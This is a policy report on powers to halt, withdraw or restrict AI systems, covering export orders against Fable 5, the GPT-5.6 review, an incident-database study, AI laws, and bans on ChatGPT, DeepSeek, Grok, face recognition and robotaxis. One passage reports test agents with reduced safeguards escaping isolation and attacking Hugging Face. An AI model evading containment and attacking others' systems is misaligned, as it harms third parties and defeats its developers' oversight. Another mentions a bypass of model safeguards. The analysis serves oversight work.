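The order shows that a government can stop a hosted model within hours if one company controls it and obeys. It did much less to remove the capability that had caused the alarm. When Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report, its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.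 Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model, so even an order to every American company would have left it in use.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the result has some outside support. Alex Stamos, a security expert who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

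But the comparison covers only what Amazon's report showed. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. If the bypass had unlocked all of that ability, attackers would have had no public substitute, and withdrawing Fable 5 would have kept something important from them. Officials had to decide before anyone had fully tested how far the bypass went. A short suspension is easier to defend on those grounds than a 19-day one, because Anthropic already had a demonstration to examine on the first evening.

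People who protect computer networks also lost access. CEPA, a think tank on relations between America and Europe, argues that the order hurt these defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. The harm to ordinary customers was probably limited, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few of them could have rebuilt their work around it.

The government would have had to restrict every comparable model to deal with the substitutes, and Rozenshtein reports that it had no plans to do so. A broader order might also have been harder to defend in court. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a judge blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling, partly because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Perez recounts that the government then replaced the ban with another that had the same effect, so the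 ruling did not end its power to impose one.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which requires a single company to get a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had earlier used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Unlike an exported chip, a hosted model's weights stay on the provider's computers.

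Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that giving foreigners access to Fable 5 counts as an export. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export only if the technology is released to that person, and a user of Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. The rules also exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce's best reply may be that access gives away some of the technology because rivals can train their own models on Fable 5's answers. But that reasoning would also cover machine-readable software, which the rules exclude.

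Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but uncertain. An answer might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a cyber weapon, but that would hardly justify blocking every answer. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries including China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

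Anthropic objected to the order but complied at once. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. An order with a weak legal basis can still stop a model for weeks, because a company that ignores it risks prosecution and a court may take months to decide.

### The request to delay GPT-5.6

The same month, OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 without being ordered to. On 26 June it offered the model's three versions to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request and that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). Officials approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026).

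About 20 organisations had access to GPT-5.6 while the government's testers at CAISI evaluated it. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. According to Quartz (2026), Sam Altman told CNBC that reviewers had raised concerns for the company to resolve. The general release began on 9 July, after the administration approved it. The review delayed the general release by at most 13 days, and possibly less, because OpenAI might have started with a limited preview anyway.

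Perez traces the government's influence here to voluntary testing agreements, the first of which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. OpenAI could legally have refused, but refusing must have looked risky, because two weeks earlier the same officials had taken a rival's newest models off the market. The delay was also easier to accept than a withdrawal, because no customer yet relied on GPT-5.6. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials had no law or oversight to guide them in choosing who could use a new model.

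### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Both cases involved the most capable models and senior officials. To find out what happens more generally, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses from systems such as chatbots, robots, self-driving cars and face recognition. It held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 to develop the method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify the other 1,400. They recorded what, if anything, had stopped each system and what could have. Perez resolved their disagreements with a set of rules and excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only a minor part.

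Of the remaining 1,213 incidents, 972 (80%) involved no stop. The other 241 divide up as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
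| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Most often, the company running the system stopped it, as Microsoft did in 2016 when it withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its first racist posts. Government agencies and courts also ordered stops. A California agency suspended the robotaxi company Pony.ai's driverless testing permit in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted face recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. Automatic cut-offs, the closest thing to the "kill switch" of public debate, were the rarest.

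The study counts a stop only if something interrupted the harm, so a withdrawal after the harm was complete doesn't count. The 80% figure is therefore not the share of harmful systems that stayed in use. In 2016, a shopping mall put away its security robots within days of one running into a small child, but the study records no stop. The distinction must be difficult to apply, because the study counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash in 2018 as a stop.

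In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In another 506, a means of stopping it existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it. For example, American courts kept using COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, for years after critics had documented racial bias, and no institution had the job of suspending it. In the remaining 126, a stop was possible in principle but the technology was missing. When a Tesla drove under a white lorry trailer in 2016, killing the car's driver, no system yet existed that could have recognised the danger in time.

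The pattern reverses for physical harms and for autonomous systems, meaning those that act over several steps with little human supervision.

| Type of harm or system | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share lacking authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Harm from information | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
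| System with little autonomy | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System that assists a person | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Autonomous system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Autonomous systems were stopped in 32% of their incidents, compared with 18% for systems with little autonomy. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous. Another possible reason is that self-driving cars need permits, which regulators can suspend.

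Autonomous systems are also not quite the same as AI agents here. The 30 cases that lacked technology involved 15 vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents, so they provide little evidence about agents that write code or break into networks. Of the 51 physical cases, 18 involved chatbots, mostly after conversations about self-harm or bad medical advice.

The database contains only reported incidents. If somebody stops a system before it does harm, there may be nothing to report, so the true share of stops is probably higher. The classification is also uncertain. In 80% of incidents, the two language models agreed on what had stopped the system before Perez resolved their differences, but they agreed on what could have stopped it in only 60%. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and corrected five of them.

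The finding about missing authority depends heavily on one classification rule. When AI-generated content such as a faked video spread through online platforms, the study classified the gap as legal, on the grounds that the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. Someone could equally call the gap technical, since platforms can't reliably screen for such content in advance. If half of the 236 legal gaps for informational harms were reclassified as technical, the share lacking authority would fall from 80% to 61% (388 of 632).

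### Stopping an agent that is already acting

Withdrawing a chatbot ends its conversations, but processes started by an AI agent may continue after the agent is stopped. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they found a way to communicate and escaped onto the internet. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the library of open models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents, according to Perez.

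OpenAI could have shut the agents down at any time, but it didn't know it needed to. Hugging Face knew the agents needed to be stopped, but could only defend its own computers. A law requiring every developer to build an off switch wouldn't have solved this problem unless somebody was also watching the agents closely enough to know when to use it.

Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent, and different organisations often control them:

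- the model
- the agent's access to tools and other services
- the server that runs the agent's program
- the servers that run the model
- the chips
- the power supply

Halting an agent at one of these points may leave the rest running. If the provider stops the model, instructions the model has already issued can still take effect. If a customer cuts off one tool, the agent may try another. Even cutting the power won't recall a sent email or reverse a payment, and it may destroy records that investigators need.

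### Legal powers to halt, recall or delete

Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven, all laws, contain a binding requirement to stop something or be able to stop it, and only three of those cover the running system itself. The table lists the main powers alongside American measures that apply to AI less directly.

| Measure | What it allows or requires | Position in late 2026 |
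|---|---|---|
| American export controls | Commerce can require a licence for foreign access | Used against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with disputed legal reach |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers can volunteer a model for review before release | In force, with no power to halt |
| American deletion orders | A company must delete models built from data it misused | Used against Everalbum and Rite Aid |
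| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, risky systems | National authorities can have a system withdrawn or recalled | Applicable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, stop function and duty to suspend | High-risk systems need a way to stop safely, and organisations using them must suspend use if they see a serious risk | Postponed to December 2027 or 2028 |
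| South Korean law | Agency heads can require an emergency shutdown if lives are in danger | In force |
| Vietnamese law | Agencies can require suspension or recall after a serious incident | In force since March 2026 |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | Regulators can suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct it | In force since 2023 |

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the letter to Anthropic. It directs officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before wider release, and it rules out reading the scheme as a licensing requirement. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the Fable order was the mandatory approval the executive order had disclaimed.

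The European Commission has the most direct power over a model like Fable 5. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. These powers should work well against a hosted model, at least within the EU, but not against open weights that people have already downloaded.

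The AI Act treats systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and policing as high-risk. Its best-known provision on stopping requires these systems to have a stop button or a similar way to halt them safely. This requirement doesn't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives a 2028 deadline for AI built into products such as medical devices. The duty on organisations to suspend a high-risk system they believe is dangerous has also been delayed. National authorities can already act against risky systems, but this will probably be easier once the detailed requirements apply.

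American regulators have gone further than others in ordering companies to delete AI models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, found that the photo app Everalbum had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition without proper consent. It ordered the company to delete both the face data and the resulting models. Deleting the data alone would have let Everalbum keep the valuable models it had built by misusing that data. A 2024 order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images it had collected for face recognition and any models derived from them, and banned it from using the technology in its shops for five years.

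The Rite Aid ban is unusual because it covers face recognition systems from any supplier. Unlike the Fable order, it rules out switching to a substitute, though only for one customer. Regulators also had to trust each company's sworn statement confirming the deletion, since they had no sure way to check that it had kept no copy. The commission acted because of how the companies had treated people's data, so the same approach might not work against a dangerous model that a developer had trained lawfully.

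Several proposals would give American officials clearer authority to order an AI system shut down. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to cut off access to a model or shut it down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain incidents. It had not become law when Perez wrote in October. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, also wants Congress to clarify that authority. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a permanent agency to review models, with emergency powers and protection against industry influence. None of these proposals would by itself stop equivalent models from running abroad.

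### What developers have prepared

Legal authority is of limited use if the company hasn't worked out how to carry out an order. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues listed possible restrictions and described how developers should prepare to use them. They borrowed from cybersecurity, where teams prepare for an attack, monitor for signs of one, respond, and then restore the service and learn from what happened.

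Most of the work of restricting a model comes before an incident, when the developer decides what evidence will trigger a restriction and who may order it. For example, if someone used a model to design a dangerous new virus, the developer would call an emergency meeting. It might then keep the model available only to customers whose safety depends on it, and move everyone else to an older model until it had fixed the problem. Software would act without approval where people would be too slow, such as in blocking the virus design itself.

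O'Brien and colleagues suggest that several people could share the authority to stop a model, much as any production-line worker in Toyota's factories can pull a cord to pause the line. They also recommend training staff to carry out the plan, and checking that the problem is gone before restoring service. They don't expect any of this to work for open-weight models.

Measured against this advice, Anthropic was partly ready in June 2026. It could cut off a model in hours, and customers could fall back on its older models. But it had no way to sort users by nationality, so an order about foreigners led it to halt access for everyone. O'Brien and colleagues had warned that restricting particular groups depends on knowing who the users are, which is especially hard when people reach a model through another company's app. But checking the nationality of hundreds of millions of people would be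 intrusive and expensive, so a developer might reasonably prefer to risk an occasional full shutdown.

Companies have published little about how they would withdraw a model. Perez compared the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found that they cover delaying development or withholding a release, but not halting a model already in use. Microsoft does ask teams, in its general AI standard, to describe how they would return to an earlier version or turn off a feature, and how long the change would take to reach every user. Companies may have more detailed unpublished plans, and the speed of Anthropic's withdrawal suggests that Anthropic at least had the tools to withdraw a model.

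Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models go further by promising to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if necessary when its most serious risks are unacceptable. But each company judges for itself whether the risks are unacceptable, while still under pressure to keep selling a popular model.

Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating how severe a bypass is. The draft scale rates a bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says it will start countermeasures immediately in the worst cases, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. The bypass that led to the Fable order would have scored low on the first criterion. But the scale doesn't bind the government,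 and officials who distrusted the company's tests could still reach a different conclusion.

In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its own use of GPT-6 Astra before release because it couldn't rule out that the model had a "Critical" cyber capability. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, moved the model into isolated test environments with limited access to networks and tools, and continued developing it.

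## Do bans on a place or a use change what people do?

A government that can't stop an AI system everywhere can still ban it in one country, school or office, or ban one use of it, such as identifying people from police photographs. Thousands of users may have to obey such a ban, whereas only the developer has to obey an order against a whole hosted model. The most careful measurements of these bans' effects come from 2023, when ChatGPT was new, had few rivals and made many more mistakes than current models, so a similar ban today could have a much larger or smaller effect.

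### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The Garante said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after responding to the regulator's concerns.

Italy lost access suddenly while other countries kept it, so economists could estimate the ban's effect by comparing changes in Italy with changes elsewhere. If Italian programmers' output fell by 5% while French programmers' output rose by 1%, the estimated effect would be a fall of 6 percentage points. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the ban.

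Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, applied this method to more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Italians who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50% less likely to release a finished version of their software in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered. This estimate rests on a rare event, since only about 2.4% of these users released anything on a given day. Broader measures of their output showed no significant change.

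The two economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers more than 36,000 programmers. It found no significant overall effect on output, except that Italians resolved fewer of the bugs and requests listed on their projects. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two business days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT had been misleading them. The paper cites a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong and people missed the errors 39% of the time.

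A longer study came to nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. In *Beyond Code* (2025), Bonabi, Bana and colleagues followed 88,022 programmers for 16 weeks and measured their output by counting the projects they started, the changes they saved and the changes they proposed to others. Output in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban. Among the newest quarter of users, it fell by about 15% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back.

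| Study | Comparison countries | Period after the ban began | Overall output | Less experienced users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Austria and France | Five business days | Releases down about 50% for two days | No separate estimate by years of experience beyond a split at 2016 |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, replacement | Austria, France and Spain | Four working days | No significant change | More active for two days |
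| Bonabi and colleagues | France and Portugal | The four-week ban and four weeks after it | Down 6.4% during the ban | Down about 15% |

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the other study's short window, but that can't fully explain it, because their own results hardly changed when they looked at only the first week of the ban. One team measured whether a programmer did anything on a given day, while the other measured how much each programmer did. They also divided beginners from experts differently. The safest reading is that a month without ChatGPT had a modest effect on programmers in 2023, and that nobody has settled which programmers lost most.

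Some Italians evidently got round the ban. Virtual private networks (VPNs) can make a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that Google searches about them rose by 52 points on Google's relative scale on the first working day after the ban, and by about 21 points on average over the working week. Use of a hard-to-block route into Tor, a network that hides where its users are, rose by roughly 9%. People who searched about VPNs didn't necessarily get round the ban, but if many did, the studies understate the effect of losing ChatGPT completely.

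### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, and China also restricts it. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for signs that scientists in these countries used it anyway. They had ChatGPT polish abstracts of scientific papers written before it existed, then trained software to tell the originals from the polished versions. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers then ran the software on preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before journal review.

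By August 2023 the software detected ChatGPT in about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. It also wrongly flagged 2% to 4.5% of preprints from before ChatGPT's release, but that error was no larger overall in the restricted countries, so it doesn't explain the gap. In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when it had no major public rival, use didn't differ significantly between the two groups. Over the whole period to March 2024, use was 7.9 percentage points higher in the restricted countries in biology and medicine, and 2.2 points higher in a sample from physics, mathematics, computing and related fields.

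Bans may have reduced ChatGPT use even though use was higher in the restricted countries, because scientists who write in a second language have more reason to want it. For example, if scientists would have used ChatGPT for 30% of Chinese preprints under free access, the restrictions cut its use by about a quarter. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still higher in the restricted ones. That makes it less likely that the restrictions greatly reduced use, though demand in China could still have been stronger than in Japan or South Korea.

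The study also detects only the polishing of abstracts, not help with experiments or code. Scientists may be better than most people at getting around restrictions. Bao and colleagues describe a market in workarounds that developed soon after ChatGPT's release. A restriction that adds a small cost and some inconvenience will probably deter casual users more than people whose careers depend on publishing in English.

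### Blocks on DeepSeek and Grok

Italy's next attempt at a ban, ordered by the same regulator, the Garante, went worse. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese company DeepSeek how it used Italians' personal data. The app was missing from Apple's and Google's Italian stores on 29 January, and the regulator announced a block on 30 January, according to Reuters' *Italy's privacy watchdog blocks Chinese AI app DeepSeek* (2025). Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* recounts that DeepSeek's companies replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European data protection law didn't apply to them.

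Removing the app from the stores stopped new downloads there but did little else. Some months later, Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that installed copies still worked and that anyone in Italy could open the website. The Garante had written to an association of internet providers, but it had no legal power to make them block the site. Italian law gives other authorities that power over pirated football and illegal betting. In 2023, OpenAI had itself cut off access from Italy, probably because it wanted to do business in Europe, whereas DeepSeek had no European office and less business there to lose.

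In January 2026 three countries blocked xAI's chatbot Grok because people on the social network X were asking it to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January, Malaysia followed within a day and the Philippines announced a ban on 15 January (Trajano 2026, *Grok*). All three said they would restore access once the companies had added safeguards. They could act quickly because they already had legal powers and technical tools that the Garante lacked, and had used them to block pornography and gambling sites.

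The images did become less common on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) examined 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December and found that about half showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January, the share was below 10%. The blocks probably explain little of this fall. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* reports that X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January, the day before the first block. Other governments were also threatening action, and the decline appeared in a general sample of Grok's images, not only in those from the three countries.

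Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after X confirmed that it had added the required measures. Indonesia restored access about a week later and kept the option of another ban, according to Marketing-Interactive. But AI Forensics found that Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images than X. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested Grok after X announced the curbs and still got sexualised pictures, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* notes that Grok's public account on X was producing fewer of them than before.

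So the governments could see and count what people posted in public, and that part improved most. They could see much less of what users made privately in the app. There seems to be no good measurement of how many Indonesians or Malaysians kept using Grok during the blocks.

### Schools and employers

New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks and devices in January 2023, mainly because of worries about cheating and wrong answers. Students could still use it on their phones or at home, where they did their homework. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, dropped the policy and wrote that the district had overlooked the technology's potential. Several other American school districts also lifted their blocks that year.

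Later surveys suggest that using AI for schoolwork became normal whatever the rules were. RAND's *AI Use in Schools Is Quickly Increasing but Guidance Lags Behind* (2025) found that 54% of American students used AI for school, as did 53% of English, maths and science teachers. Only 45% of head teachers reported having any policy or guidance on it. The Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) also found that 54% of American teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork. In Britain, the Higher Education Policy Institute's *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* found that the share of undergraduates using AI for assessed work rose from 53% to 88% in a year. None of these surveys compares schools that ban AI with similar schools that don't, so they don't show how much a ban reduces use.

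Some teachers have stopped trying to police AI use in homework and now test students under supervision instead. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that sales of blue books, the paper booklets for handwritten exams, had risen by 80% at the University of California, Berkeley, over two academic years. A ban on AI works fairly well during these exams, but they take time to mark and can't replace a long research essay.

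Employers had a similar experience. Samsung banned chatbots such as ChatGPT on company devices in May 2023 after engineers pasted confidential source code into one. JPMorgan Chase restricted ChatGPT the same year, then in 2024 began giving staff its own tool, built on outside companies' models. The tool let the bank control where its data went and gave employees most of what they wanted.

Many workers use AI against the rules. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Nearly half of the employees who used AI admitted to breaking company policy with it, for example by putting confidential information into a public chatbot, and 57% had hidden their use of AI. BlackFog, which sells data-security software and so benefits from making the problem look large, surveyed 2,000 workers at large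 British and American companies for a report published in January 2026. About half used AI tools that their employer had not approved, and 63% considered this acceptable if the employer offered no approved tool. The second finding suggests that employers could reduce unapproved use by offering an approved tool.

Bans on one supplier should be easier to enforce. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security told federal agencies to stop using DeepSeek (Kitson, 2026, *US federal agencies are no longer allowed to use DeepSeek*). Agencies must remove DeepSeek's own tools, and other companies' products built on its models, from all government hardware. The agencies own the computers and can inspect them, and staff can switch to an American model. Other companies' products will be harder to remove, because it may not be clear which open-weight model they use.

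### Face recognition by the police

Facial recognition software can compare a photograph from a crime scene with millions of stored faces and give the police a name within seconds. The name can be wrong, and several Americans have been jailed for crimes they didn't commit because officers trusted a false match. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other agencies from using the technology. More than a dozen others had followed by 2021, including Boston and Portland, Oregon. San Francisco soon had to amend its ban because the wording also covered the face-scanning locks on city employees' iPhones.

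Some governments reversed their bans because of rising crime and pressure from the police. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using face recognition without specific permission from the state legislature, but a year later it allowed them to use it under conditions. New Orleans banned it in December 2020, then in July 2022 allowed police to use it for violent crimes. *Politico* found in 2023 that the New Orleans police had completed 15 searches in about ten months under the new rule. Nine produced no match, and three of the six matches were wrong.

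Where bans remained, some officers asked colleagues elsewhere to run facial recognition searches for them. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had made such requests at least five times since the ban, and police in Austin, Texas, at least 13 times. San Francisco's department said none of its requests had produced a match. These numbers are small for large forces over several years, so the bans probably stopped most searches. But they include only the requests reporters could find in records, and an informal request may leave no record.

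New Orleans had a larger workaround. Its 2022 rules allowed searches for particular suspects, but a private organisation, Project NOLA, ran more than 200 cameras that scanned passers-by for people on a watch list and sent alerts to officers' phones. The alerts had been running for about two years when the police superintendent paused them, a few weeks before the *Washington Post* revealed them in May 2025. The rules covered systems the police operated, so they did not prevent officers from receiving alerts from a system run by someone else.

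San Francisco, Boston and Portland seem to have kept their bans, but the wider movement has shifted towards setting conditions on use. By the end of 2024 about 15 states had laws limiting police use of face recognition, some by requiring a warrant or restricting it to serious crimes. Detroit agreed in a 2024 legal settlement that its police would not arrest anyone on a face match alone. Such a condition is easier to check than a ban, because a defence lawyer can ask what other evidence there was. City rules don't bind federal agents, and in 2025 immigration officers began identifying people in the street with a face-recognition app on their phones.

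### Robotaxis

California took Cruise's driverless cars off its roads in a day by suspending the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, about three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The state's motor vehicle department said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had withheld information about the accident. Two days later, Cruise also stopped its driverless cars in other states, where the order had no force, and it never returned to a full driverless service.

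California imposed a narrower restriction on Waymo, which had opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 November 2026, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody had been hurt. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. Its cars were still running on city streets a week later. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that Waymo had issued two safety recalls by the end of November, one of which still had no fix.

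The ban could reduce safety if passengers go by ordinary car instead. Waymo calculates that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But Waymo has driven mostly on city streets, so that figure is weak evidence about safety on freeways, and weaker still about unusual situations such as a police roadblock, which were California's concern.

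A permit requirement is much easier to enforce on a robotaxi company than a ban is on a chatbot's users. The state knows who the operator is before any car goes on the road. The cars have number plates, cameras record them, and a company can't carry paying passengers in secret. Somebody who stole Waymo's software would still need a fleet of cars fitted with sensors, places to charge them and a permit. By contrast, a blocked chatbot can be serving the same customers from a computer abroad by that evening.

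Permits also let regulators impose proportionate restrictions. They can limit where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars may drive, so California could close the freeways to Waymo and leave the rest of its service alone. A company that loses its permit has to show that its cars are safe before getting it back, whereas the Garante had to find a way to make DeepSeek obey. In the meantime, passengers can take a taxi with a human driver.

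Companies can still arrange their business to fall outside the rule. When Tesla began a ride service in the San Francisco area in 2025, it had no permit to carry passengers without a driver, so it put employees in the driver's seat and let the software do much of the driving. This workaround kept a person at the wheel, which was largely the purpose of the permit rules.

### Writers and therapists

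Hollywood's screenwriters got limits on AI through a strike. The Writers Guild of America stopped work for 148 days in 2023, and its agreement with the studios set out four main rules:

- Text from an AI doesn't count as literary material, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay.
- A studio can't require a writer to use AI.
- A writer may choose to use AI if the studio consents.
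- A studio must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI.

These terms regulate the use of AI but don't forbid it. They are practical to enforce because a limited number of studios sign the agreement, writers can see much of what happens, and the guild can take a breach to arbitration. A studio that openly broke the rules would risk its relations with nearly every experienced screenwriter in the country. But the guild can't easily tell whether a writer secretly used a chatbot at home, and the agreement doesn't bind companies that never signed it. It also doesn't protect the number of jobs, only their terms. Television writing jobs under guild contracts fell by 42% in the 2023–24 season, mostly because studios made fewer series and the strike interrupted work.

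The agreement expired in May 2026 and a successor replaced it. A union therefore has to win the same protection again every few years, in exchange for whatever the studios then demand. Having to renegotiate is a weakness if studios come to depend on AI scripts, but it also lets both sides correct rules that turn out badly.

Several states have used professional rules to restrict AI therapy. An Illinois law of August 2025 forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and, with a client's consent, for tasks such as transcribing sessions, but not to make treatment decisions or talk to clients on their behalf. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada passed a similar law that year. Utah allows mental health chatbots but regulates disclosure, advertising and the sale of users' data.

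The Illinois law led at least one company to make its therapy app, Ash, unavailable in the state. Its effect on users is less clear. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain et al., 2025) found that about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Most of them probably used general chatbots, which the law mostly doesn't cover because they don't advertise themselves as therapists. A teenager in Illinois who loses Ash can ask ChatGPT the same question. The law might therefore move people from a product designed for distress to one that wasn't, though nobody appears to have measured this. It constrains human therapists more, because they could lose their licences.

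### Which features make a restriction hold

The two Italian cases come closest to a controlled comparison. The same regulator applied the same area of law, but OpenAI withdrew its service and DeepSeek mostly didn't. Everyone knew who ran DeepSeek, so an identifiable operator was not enough to make a ban work. The operator also needed something in Italy that it was afraid to lose. A licence is the clearest example, because the regulator can take it away without first winning a case abroad.

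The visibility of a violation seems to matter about as much. Police departments are identifiable and have plenty to lose, yet the New Orleans alerts went on for about two years because the public couldn't see them. A robotaxi that ignores a roadblock is soon on video. Similarly, AI use is easier to see in an exam hall than in homework, and Grok's output is easier to see in public posts than in its private app. Regulators can sometimes make hidden uses visible, for instance by requiring police to log every face search or studios to disclose AI text.

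Fewer people want to break a ban when they have an acceptable alternative. Passengers can take taxis and JPMorgan's staff can use the bank's own tool, but a Chinese biologist in 2023 had no legal tool as good as ChatGPT for polishing English. The alternative helps only if it lacks the feature that prompted the ban. An approved chatbot solves a workplace's problem of leaked data, but it wouldn't stop a student from using it to write an essay.

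These features are often all present in police forces, studios and transport companies, but are mostly missing when someone asks a chatbot for something in private.

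## Does holding a capability back for a time do any good?

Delaying a capability helps only if people use the time to prepare. Otherwise, the same damage happens later. During a delay, software makers can repair flaws before attackers learn to find them, hospitals and banks can prepare for new kinds of attack, and researchers can study a system's harms while few people have it. The value of a delay also depends on who has to wait, since attackers may find a substitute sooner than the people trying to stop them.

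### Adapting before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this time an "adaptation buffer". It begins when there is a clear forecast of what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when the capability is widely available. Suppose testers show in January that a private model can break into a water company's control systems, and in October a free model can do the same. Water companies have the nine months in between to improve their defences.

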